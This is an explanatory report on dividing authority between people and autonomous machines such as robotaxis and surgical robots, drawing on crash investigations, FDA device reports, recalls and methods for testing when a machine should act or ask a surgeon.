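On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and ran over her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together a timeline from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi stopped with the woman underneath 1.78 seconds after impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

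The taxi dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped when her body interfered with a wheel and the software registered a fault in the car's movement, though it never detected that anyone was there. Without that fault, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains why the taxi moved. The software chose between staying still and pulling over based on the type of collision it detected. It misclassified this one as a side collision and pulled over to get out of traffic. Cruise's remedy was a software update that would have kept the taxi where it was. NHTSA closed its investigation after the recall, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased business and that none of its systems remained on public roads.

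The taxi pulled over to reduce risk, but staying where it was would have been fairly safe. It would have blocked a lane for a few minutes, while moving could injure anyone the sensors had missed. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval to move. Waiting for approval in this case would have done almost no harm, and the person giving it would have had evidence the software had failed to use.

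The taxi also made the opposite error by braking too late. The woman entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the taxi did not send its braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact. Making the taxi more cautious or more decisive in general would have corrected either the late braking or the hasty decision to move off, and worsened the other. It needed separate rules that allowed it to brake at once but required it to ask before moving again.

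Errors like this are hard to find in advance. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

### Sudden bleeding during autonomous surgery

A surgical robot could face a similar emergency if it cut an artery. Holding still would be safe for the machine but not for the patient. How much a delay matters depends on the size of the vessel. If a large vessel bled two litres a minute, the patient would lose 100 millilitres during a three-second wait for a surgeon at the controls. During a half-minute wait for a team to detach the robot, the patient would lose a litre, about a fifth of an adult's blood. If a small vessel bled 50 millilitres a minute, the patient would lose only 25 millilitres in that half-minute, and the robot could stop and call the surgeon.

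The robot's possible responses also differ in how easily a surgeon could reverse them.

| Response | What could go wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop cutting and switch off the current | Little, though the bleeding continues | Yes | The machine alone, at once |
| Press on the bleeding point | Pressure could tear fragile tissue or miss the source | Usually | The machine alone, within a force limit, if it can see the source |
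| Suck away the blood | Suction could dislodge a clot | Partly | The machine alone, gently, to restore the view |
| Withdraw the instruments | A tool may have been holding a vessel closed | Not the blood loss that follows | The surgeon approves, unless the tool is clearly not holding anything |
| Apply a temporary clamp | It could crush a duct or cut off an organ's blood supply | In part, and only for a limited time | The surgeon approves if there is time |
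| Place a permanent clip or burn the vessel shut | It could close or destroy the wrong structure | No | The surgeon |

Pressure is the most useful item on the list because it can make waiting for a person possible when it otherwise wouldn't be. Like chest compressions during a cardiac arrest, it gives somebody time to fix the problem. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because a jet that recovers late is as safe as one that recovers early. The AI has no reason to delay pressure in this way, because a bleeding patient loses blood from the first second.

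A clip is different because, although it might stop the bleeding fastest, blood hides the anatomy, and a clip placed blindly near the gallbladder could close the common bile duct. The robot's information about the scene would be least reliable when the need to act was greatest, the same combination that injured the woman in San Francisco. If the robot can no longer tell where the blood is coming from, it should therefore give up its authority to act, as Auto GCAS does when its sensor data is doubtful, and instead keep its instruments still and sound an alarm.

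The hardest case is when pressure does not control a large bleed and the surgeon does not answer. A defibrillator's designers can treat no response as permission because the patient is probably unconscious and will die without a shock. An operating room should have other people in it, so requiring someone at the bedside who can take over would be better than letting the robot place a clip unseen. A hospital that cannot provide that person has a good reason not to use the robot for operations near large vessels.

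There is little evidence that a robot could reliably carry out even the safer responses. Laboratory systems have detected flowing blood in camera images and suctioned it away, which helps a surgeon see but does not close the vessel. Tests of the kidney and gallbladder robots could not show whether the robots can stop bleeding, because the test organs had no circulation.

If a robot did manage to press on a bleeding vessel, waiting for the surgeon would then do much less harm than before. The robot should therefore keep pressing until the surgeon tells it to release, even though lifting an instrument away looks like its most harmless movement.

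## What device-failure reports show about who was in control

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because the car had recorded what its software detected and did. When a surgical robot fails, the public record is usually a short report in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device problems. These reports show what kinds of failure occur but not how often, and they seldom contain enough detail to establish whether the surgeon or the machine was in control.

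### How MAUDE reports arise

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file reports, while doctors and patients can choose to. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a report describes an incident in which a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Each report lists the device, its manufacturer, dates and a broad event type, such as "injury" or "malfunction". Almost everything else is in a written description, to which the manufacturer can add comments.

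*Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a treatment for high blood pressure, explains the limits of such reports. MAUDE does not include how often doctors used a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Many incidents go unreported, and others may appear more than once. The descriptions often leave out the operator's experience and the timing of events. A report also does not establish that the device caused the harm.

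The number of reports can also jump without the robots becoming any less safe, because reporting habits change. Between 2006 and 2013, the annual number of reports on surgical robots rose about 32-fold, while the number of operations rose only tenfold. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) points out that in 2012 the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery.

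### Surgeon-controlled robots, 2000 to 2013

Alemzadeh and colleagues used language-processing software to find and sort 10,624 reports filed from 2000 to 2013, and checked the results by hand. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that time, roughly 160 for every report. They mainly used the teleoperated da Vinci robot.

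Unintended operation of instruments accounted for 1,078 reports (10.1%), including 52 injuries and two deaths. The paper's abstract gives 8.6%, but its text and table both give 10.1%. The category covers movements that started without a command or that the surgeon could not stop. It also covers instruments that did not work or that the robot failed to recognise, so we don't know how many of the 1,078 reports involved a robot moving by itself.

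Even a lawsuit may not establish who was in control. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) lists a gallbladder operation in which a da Vinci arm allegedly moved spontaneously and tore the patient's liver. The claim cited both device malfunction and improper use, and was settled for $700,000.

Alemzadeh and colleagues also counted interruptions. Surgical teams restarted the robot in 3.1% of reports, switched to another surgical technique in 7.3% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. The 780 switches amount to about 45 per 100,000 operations. Hospitals that studied their own operations found that robot failures forced a switch in about 900 per 100,000 on average. The hospitals may not have been typical, but a 20-fold gap suggests that MAUDE misses most of these events.

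Many interruptions began when the robot detected a fault it could not correct and stopped itself. Of the 536 reports of such system errors, 43% led to a restart and 62% to a switch of technique. The robot had the authority to stop but not to choose a cut, and people had to decide what to do next. Only 24 of these reports were labelled "injury" or "death". That is mildly reassuring about stopping, although the labels are unreliable. Across the whole database, Alemzadeh and colleagues found 160 reports that described an injury under another label.

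The reports also don't reliably show how often people, rather than devices, are at fault. In 410 injury reports filed up to 2012, 62% of the injuries involved a device malfunction and 7% a mistake by the surgeon or staff. In the malpractice cases that Keenan and colleagues reviewed, negligent surgery was the most common claim, at 82%. These figures don't really conflict, because MAUDE collects suspected device problems and malpractice suits usually accuse doctors.

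The 2000–2013 figures are old, but recent writing still relies on them, sometimes inaccurately. One table in Keenan and colleagues' review, published in July 2026, gives the injury figure as 13.1 per 10,000 reports instead of the correct 13.1 per 100.

### Hip-replacement robots

More recent reports cover robots that enforce a plan. In a hip replacement, the surgeon hollows out the socket with a rotating tool called a reamer and presses an artificial cup into it. The robot guides the reamer and the cup using the registered model of the bone. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 reports from 2017 to 2021 describing 546 separate problems. Of these, 146 reported a delay, which lasted 17.9 minutes on average.

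More than half of the problems were hardware failures, such as a broken handle. Surgeons switched to manual technique after four of the 304 hardware failures, but after 32 of the 52 software failures. The difference makes sense because a team can often replace a broken handle, but can do little with a robot that cannot locate the bone. That happens when the robot cannot complete registration, which was the most common software failure.

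Other problems directly concerned control. The robot moved unexpectedly in 12 cases, eight of which led to a switch to manual technique. In 18 cases the reamer went outside the robot's permitted boundary. In four cases somebody had planned the operation for the wrong side of the body. Surgical teams discovered at least 20 badly angled cups only after surgery, when stopping the robot could no longer help.

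### TruDi: full authority and a wrong position

The most disputed recent reports concern TruDi, a navigation system that tracks a surgeon's instruments inside a patient's head and shows their position on a screen, but does not move anything itself. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared reports from before and after that change.

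In about three years on the market before the change, TruDi had seven malfunction reports and one injury report. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These reports described injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. In one case spinal fluid leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

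The annual number of reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three to about 25. Reuters doesn't say how many operations used TruDi, and if that number also rose ninefold, the risk per operation may not have changed. Publicity can also prompt reports. The increase is a good reason to investigate the system, but it is not evidence that AI made it more dangerous.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas over operations in 2022 and 2023, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device. Acclarent denies the claims and says that it only distributed TruDi. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is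 "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and the system or its AI. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026, and no outcome appears to have been made public since.

The advertised AI feature identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. Showing the tip of an instrument in the right place is a more basic function, which a navigation system needs with or without AI. TruDi's recalls suggest that this function can fail for several reasons:

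| Recall began | Problem | Units |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019, before the AI was added | Poor calibration made the system show the wrong orientation for the tip of a suction instrument | Three production lots |
| September 2023 | The displayed tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, differed from its real position | 141 |
| July 2024 | Another suction instrument had the wrong calibration | 265 |
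| October 2025 | Certain combinations of adapter and patient tracker might not meet the specified accuracy | 1,198 |

The first entry comes from AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0826-2020* (2020), and the last two come from RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) and *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025). The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause of the 2023 recall as a software design change, without specifying whether the change involved AI. That recall also does not explain the strokes, because it concerned curettes, while the lawsuits concern operations to widen the sinus openings with a balloon.

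The case is relevant to the question of authority even if AI had nothing to do with the injuries. The surgeon chose each movement, made it by hand and could stop at any time. If the allegations are true, that control gave the patients little protection, because the screen wrongly showed the instrument in a safe place. A lawyer for one patient told a judge that the surgeon's records contained no sign that the surgeon knew the instrument was near the carotid artery, which supplies the brain.

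Even when a person is in charge, the machine's information still needs to be tested. In *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery*, Allen, Talmadge and Citardi (2024) note that surgeons report position errors of more than 3 mm with sinus navigation, although published tests have found errors below 1 mm. Before working near an artery, a surgeon could touch a visible landmark with the instrument and check the screen, much as surgeons do with the checkpoint for bone robots. This would catch many errors, but it would miss any that affect only another part of the anatomy or another instrument.

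### Therac-25: permission to proceed

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, is an older example of how a person can let a machine continue after it has correctly stopped. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and published their findings in 1993.

The machine often paused during treatment and displayed a brief code that meant almost nothing to the operator. After many of these pauses, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Most pauses turned out to be harmless, so operators became used to pressing the key.

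In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, quickly corrected a mistake in a patient's settings. This triggered a software fault, and the machine delivered a huge dose of radiation. It then paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little. The operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The camera in the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear that the patient was in pain.

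The machine could stop treatment and only a person could resume it, which was a sensible division of authority in principle. But the operator had no useful evidence for deciding whether to resume, and the one relevant number on the screen was wrong. In the ask-or-act rule, the operator's catch rate would have been close to zero. A working camera might have raised it, but requiring a second key press would not have. The operators' habit also differs from ordinary automation bias, because they were clearing what looked like a nuisance rather than following a recommendation.

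A surgical robot that stops often could encourage the same habit. If its developers let a surgeon resume with one button, the screen should explain the fault and show evidence that does not come from the faulty part. A stop with no identified cause should be harder to clear than one caused by, say, a loose cable.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a device problem than a single report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. According to Tuoi Tre News, a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of FDA authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

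Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. It was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone.

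The link with hardware is the better supported of the two. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that combined devices had 4.45 times the risk of recall, with a plausible range of 1.92 to 10.66. For devices whose records lacked information about clinical studies, they estimated 1.39 times the risk, but the range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Clinical testing is still worthwhile, but these data don't prove that it prevents recalls.

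The most common problems among recalled devices were problems of use, meaning that people had not used a device as its manufacturer expected. These affected 12 of the 43 devices, while software problems affected 11. A problem of use is not always the user's fault, since a confusing display or an impractical instruction may have caused it. Manufacturers also often write the reports, and in Alemzadeh and colleagues' data, they and distributors filed about 98% of them. Medtronic, which makes heart monitors, told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some reports of missed abnormal rhythms. It said that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm in 16 reported cases, but it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each.

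Recall rates are weak evidence about machines that cut, because 692 of the 903 devices were for radiology, where AI mostly analyses images. The rates are more relevant to the information a surgeon receives before approving a cut.

### Sorting the cases by what failed

Alemzadeh and colleagues closely examined one report of a failed handover. During a chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The surgeon apparently chose to work the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique. The operation became very long, the gas that kept the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured.

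| What failed | Example | Who had authority | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | TruDi allegedly showed instruments in the wrong place | The surgeon held all of it | Checking the tip against a visible landmark |
| Planning | Hip operations planned for the wrong side | The surgeon normally approves the plan, and the robot enforces it | Confirming the side without using the robot's plan |
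| Motion | A hip robot moved unexpectedly | The surgeon, but the robot moved anyway | A stop control within reach and a separate limit on movement |
| Handover | The chest operation continued after the robot stopped | The robot stopped itself, and the surgeon decided how to continue | A rehearsed rule for when to switch technique |
| Human review | Therac-25 operators resumed after unexplained pauses | The machine could stop, and the operator could resume | A clear explanation and a view of the patient |

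Most serious cases involve more than one failure. The Therac-25 first delivered the wrong dose because of a software fault, and human review then failed to prevent a second dose. A reamer that leaves its boundary may have moved wrongly or followed a misplaced boundary. Graefe and colleagues count this problem as inaccurate reaming in one table and as a software failure in another.

Sorted in the same way, about 48 of the 546 hip problems involved sensing or measurement, four involved planning and 30 involved motion. Most of the rest were broken parts or complications after surgery. Surgeons switched to manual technique in 71 reports, and each switch was a handover, but none of the published categories covers handover or human review. The counts are therefore not evidence that handovers and human review rarely fail.

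### The facts a report would need

Four facts would usually show who was in control: the machine's mode, the alerts it gave, how long the person had to respond, and who could stop the machine. The Tempe crash and the TruDi strokes show how much the available evidence varies.

| Fact | Tempe crash | TruDi strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The car was driving itself under supervision | The surgeon moved the instruments; the state of the AI functions is not public |
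| Alerts | None until just before impact | Not public |
| Time to respond | Known to a tenth of a second | Not public |
| Who could stop | The operator; the software within Uber's limits | The surgeon |

Nobody appears to have counted how often MAUDE reports contain these facts. The database has no standard field for any of them, so they appear only if somebody includes them in the description. Only 53.8% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied identified even the type of surgery. Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others could easily include AI problems that the person filing the report didn't recognise. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions how well a reporting system built for all medical devices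 captures problems particular to AI.

The machines probably store some of the missing facts. Allen and colleagues used TruDi's system logs to reconstruct the accuracy of 98 position readings in 20 patients. A manufacturer could attach similar logs to an injury report, along with the alerts and the surgeon's commands. Alemzadeh and colleagues also recommend better logging and displays that help the team deal with a fault during the operation.

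Better logs would still leave out most of the occasions when supervision worked. The review *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Of those reports, 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. A surgeon who notices a wrong plan, rejects it and finishes safely may see no reason to file a report. Without those cases, nobody can use MAUDE to calculate what share of a machine's errors people catch, even if the remaining reports carefully describe who was in control.

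## Testing how much authority a system can be given

Before a machine operates on patients, developers have to measure how often it is wrong and how often people catch its mistakes, because accident reports cannot show either. It is best to test one irreversible step at a time, such as cutting the cystic duct in a gallbladder removal. A sensible order is to look for hazards on paper, test the machine by itself and then with a surgeon, and finally check whether it signals for help when it should.

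### Hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25 overdoses, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, such as a surgeon and a robot's software, and show the commands each gives and the feedback it receives. They then consider four ways each command could be unsafe: it could be missing when needed, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for too long or too short a time. For each unsafe command, they look for causes, such as a delayed image or a confusing display, and write a rule to prevent it.

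*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a two-armed prototype robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Some patients cannot hold the posture themselves, and staff cannot support them during the exposure because of the radiation. An X-ray is much less dangerous than a surgical cut, but the radiation dose is also irreversible.

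The team worked with radiographers and people with limited mobility to divide a session into eight steps. They used a related method, SHARD, to find technical faults, such as a movement that starts too early, and STPA to find human mistakes. For example, a radiographer might approve a motion plan without checking its safety margins, or a patient might move before the arms have returned to rest.

Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or misreading what the system was doing, rather than from broken parts. Most of the resulting rules block a command until certain conditions hold. The X-ray stays locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed, all at the same time. After an interruption, the system must check the posture, the planned path and the patient's readiness again before it moves.

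The same analysis of a robot's command to cut the cystic duct might produce these rules:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The robot waits indefinitely with the tissue stretched | Relax the tissue after a set time and call the surgeon |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The robot cuts the wrong tube | Block the cut until the surgeon has marked the duct without seeing the robot's choice |
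| Wrong time or order | The robot cuts before the clips have latched, or after the tissue has moved | Block the cut until a sensor confirms the clips, and cancel the approval if the tube moves |
| Wrong duration | A stop leaves the duct half cut | Decide beforehand whether the blades should open or finish closing |

Rules designed for one machine may be dangerous in another. After a fault, MammoBot goes into a relaxed posture that exerts little force, which would be the wrong response for a surgical arm holding a bleeding vessel closed.

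The MammoBot analysis is based on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement, not on observations of a robot in clinical use, so Stefanakos and colleagues treat the rules as a starting point for testing. *Physical AI* adds that STPA cannot guarantee that the analysts' model is complete. If the analysts assume that a surgeon can always recognise the duct, they may write a rule that requires the surgeon's confirmation and never find out that the confirmation is unreliable.

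### Testing the machine alone

Hardware tests should record the worst result as well as the average. In tests of the research robot described in *ARTS*, the point where an instrument would pass through the patient's body wall was off by about 0.35 mm on average and 1.09 mm at worst. After an emergency stop, a tool the robot was holding drifted by at most 0.014 mm, a very good result for a safe hold.

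The next step is to cause faults on purpose. When a robot fails in ordinary use, nobody knows the cause for certain, so it is hard to judge whether the software diagnosed it correctly. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) created the failures in a simulation. They weakened the robot's grip, made objects heavier, more slippery or hidden from view, and dimmed the lights.

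A simple program that used the robot's force readings correctly identified why an object had slipped from its grip 99% of the time. No program that used camera images did better than 55%. Grip strength, weight and friction are not visible in images, so those programs were bound to do worse, but the result still illustrates that better software cannot make up for a missing sensor. For example, a camera may not show that a clip has failed to close.

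Another program in the same study scored 99.8% at diagnosing failed placements, but only 60.5% when the camera angle changed, because it had learned where a container usually appeared in the picture. Gallbladder software may also rely on position, so testers should include specimens with the cystic duct on the right.

Changes like these can sharply lower a system's success rate. *Physical AI* describes a robot control model whose success rate fell from 95.3% to 16.8% when testers moved the camera. In another set of tests, single changes reduced models' success by 30–50%, and several changes together reduced it by at least 75%. Tests of a surgical robot should therefore combine changes, such as smoke, bleeding and an abnormal duct in the same trial.

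Tests should report a system's success rate on unusual anatomy separately, because an overall rate would hide poor performance on such cases if they were rare. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* describes a robot that pulls and folds soft tissue. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials that resembled its training, but in only one of 15 with unfamiliar shapes, awkward grasping points or folds that required several movements.

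Testers should also disconnect sensors, freeze the camera image and shift the depth readings by a few millimetres. The robot passes if it detects the fault and goes into a safe hold. A frozen image is harder to detect than a missing one because it looks normal, although software can detect it by checking each image's timestamp.

### Testing the surgeon and the machine together

Airports already measure how often screeners catch threats by planting fake ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes software that adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

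A surgical version of the planted-image tests used in airport baggage screening would show surgeons a series of plans, some deliberately wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject. It should also count how many good plans they reject, because a surgeon who rejected everything would catch every wrong one. The wrong plans should copy mistakes the machine has made in earlier tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some planted images look unrealistic, which could make the airport system less effective. Unrealistic surgical plans would be easy to spot, so surgeons would seem better at catching the machine's mistakes than they are.

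The planted plans should also be rare, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. This makes the test slow. If one plan in 50 is wrong, a surgeon has to review 1,500 plans to see 30 wrong ones, which takes 125 operations at 12 plans per operation, as with the kidney robot. To show with 95% confidence that surgeons catch at least 90% of wrong plans, a hospital would need them to catch 29 out of 29. If surgeons actually catch about 40%, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 planted plans.

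Most of this work belongs on phantoms and in simulators. During a real operation, a planted plan would take up the patient's time, and the software would need to reliably stop the robot from carrying it out if the surgeon approved it.

Takeover tests should start at random moments so that the surgeon cannot predict them. *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (2017) criticised surgical simulators for leaving out dangerous incidents, so developers may have to add them. Some alarms should be false, to show whether surgeons overreact.

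A test of how quickly people respond to a failure needs a fixed point from which to start timing. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* defined in advance when the robot had failed and measured each person's response time from that point. The type of failure explained about three times as much of the variation in response time as the person's level of experience did. A surgical test that used only one type of failure could therefore be very misleading.

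The slowest responses matter most, and a small test can easily miss them. A test with 15 takeovers has a 54% chance of including at least one response from the slowest 5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 takeovers, and having the same chance of including one from the slowest 1% takes 299.

The results should also report the first attempt separately. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* reviews a series of 20 simulated switches to open surgery in which the team clarified everyone's role and rearranged the operating theatre after the first run. A hospital that has not rehearsed should expect times closer to those of the first run than the last.

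### Testing whether the machine asks

A machine can err by not requesting help when it needs it or by requesting help when it doesn't. To count these errors, testers have to know what would have happened without help. Jiang and colleagues treated an alert from their exploring robot as unnecessary if nobody responded and the robot still made progress. Testers can safely withhold help from a surgical robot only when it is working on a phantom or on removed tissue.

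The soft-tissue robot's developers counted both kinds of mistake in 40 trials on chicken and beef. The robot runs five versions of its control software and decides whether to ask for help based on how their disagreement changes after the first movement. One rule used only disagreement about where to move the tissue. A stricter rule also asked for help if the versions disagreed about how to rotate it.

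| Rule | Failed to ask when it needed help | Asked without needing help | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 2 of 21 | 4 of 19 | 86% |
| Position or rotation | 1 of 21 | 9 of 19 | 80% |

Ask-F1 is a score that Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, proposed for AI agents that write software. It combines precision, the share of questions that were useful, with recall, the share of problems that the agent asked about:

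Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent cannot score well by asking about everything. One that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five problems scores only 14.5%.

For an irreversible step, however, Ask-F1 can give the wrong rule the higher score. The position-only rule scores higher for the tissue robot because Ask-F1 weights both mistakes equally. The stricter rule made five more needless requests and one fewer dangerous omission, so it is better whenever an omission does more than five times as much harm as a needless request. That is almost certainly true of cutting a duct. Surgical tests should therefore weight each mistake by its harm. They also need more trials, because the difference in omissions between these two rules comes from a single trial.

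A rule that works for one task may not work for another. When the same robot worked on tissue alongside an arm controlled by a person, the position rule made the robot request help in seven of ten trials, although it needed help in only one.

A system that can do a task well may still fail to ask for information it needs. Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured important details in 300 programming and database tasks. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks when given all the details, but only 5–39% when they had to notice what was missing and ask for it. Training on a version of the Ask-F1 score improved a smaller model's ability to do this, so newer models may be much better. The gaps usually became apparent only after the agent had started work. A surgical test should also include gaps that appear only partway through, since an abnormal duct may become visible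 only after dissection.

The tests should also check that the machine asks questions for the right reasons. Pathak and Krishna set a penalty of 10 units for a wrong repair and 3 for a question. With those penalties, a robot should ask when its diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. If the penalty for a question is 6, the threshold drops to 24%. The models they tested asked about equally often even when the penalty for a question changed fourfold. In half the cases the researchers examined, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of a list to the beginning cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%.

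These were small models, but the same checks would suit any system. A surgical robot should be less likely to ask when a delay would do more harm, and the order of the options should not affect its decision.

### What a run without failures proves

If a machine completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a perfect run.

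| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 77 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The kidney robot that Kilmer and colleagues built made 77 cuts in eight operations without entering a tumour. That record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 31% per operation or 3.8% per cut. The two limits are equivalent, because a robot that fails in 3.8% of cuts and makes about ten cuts per operation will fail in about 31% of operations.

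The limit of 3.8% holds only if the cuts are independent, and they probably aren't. If the software misjudges where a tumour lies, several cuts in that operation may be wrong. A common correction replaces the number of cuts with a smaller effective number:

n(effective) = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of cuts per operation and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. Even a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1 makes the 77 cuts equivalent to about 41 independent ones and raises the limit to 7%. The operations may not be independent either, because the phantoms were made from scans of only four patients. If success depends mainly on the patient's anatomy, there were in effect four trials, and the limit is 53%.

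The tests were too small to rule out a failure rate this high, but that doesn't mean the robot is likely to fail that often.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. It has to choose the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get a lucky run. *Physical AI* describes sequential tests for comparing systems. These tests allow a team to stop early without this problem and need up to 32% fewer trials. A software update can change how the machine behaves, so results from the old version may not apply to the new one.

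Bile duct injuries occur in about 3 in 1,000 gallbladder removals. A robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that its rate is no higher. A direct comparison would need roughly 16,000 patients in each group to show that the robot halves the rate. No developer can collect this evidence before the robot's first operation on a patient, so testing has to continue while the robot is in use.

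### Simulation and real tissue

A simulator could run 3,000 operations overnight, but a perfect result would only put an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator. The result is useful only to the extent that the simulator predicts reality. *Physical AI* describes one simulator whose results had a correlation of 0.92 with the real success rates of six versions of a robot's software on three kinds of task. That is encouraging, but none of the tasks involved living tissue, which stretches, tears and bleeds. Simulators that learn physics from video can also overestimate success by showing physically impossible actions as successful.

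Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures than for proving that there are none. Software can search thousands of combinations of anatomy, lighting and sensor faults for the ones that make the robot cut the wrong tube. Developers can then recreate the worst combinations on real tissue.

Nagy and Haidegger grade test environments on a five-step scale: training models, simple phantoms, realistic rigid anatomy, realistic soft anatomy, and soft anatomy that changes as it would in a living body. Developers could move up this scale and predict the failure rate before each step. If the simulator predicts two failures in 100 trials and ten occur on the phantom, they should correct the simulator before relying on it again.

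### Extending authority in stages

A workshop that Wachs organised for surgeons, engineers and US government agencies concluded that autonomy in medicine will be incremental and layered. Nobody appears to have published thresholds for giving a robot more authority over a surgical cut. This table uses illustrative numbers for cutting the cystic duct.

| Stage | What the machine does | What it needs to advance | What should send it back |
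|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records which tube it would cut, without showing anyone | 3,000 choices with no wrong tube, including a set number of abnormal ducts | A major software change |
| Approval | Proposes each cut and makes it if the surgeon agrees | 1,000 operations with no duct injury, and no wrong tube among its proposals | Any wrong cut, or a catch rate below 90% in tests with planted errors |
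| Veto only | Announces each cut, waits, and makes it unless the surgeon objects | Nothing further | Any wrong cut, or too many justified vetoes |

Silent running tests the software on real anatomy without putting patients at risk or influencing the surgeon. Since American surgeons remove at least 750,000 gallbladders a year, 3,000 silent trials are a realistic target. When the software's output differs from the surgeon's judgment, independent experts would have to decide which was right.

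This stage tests only the machine's proposals. *Physical AI* points out that recorded data cannot show how a robot's errors build up once its own actions change the scene. The approval stage is the first test of whether the machine can make the cut in patients.

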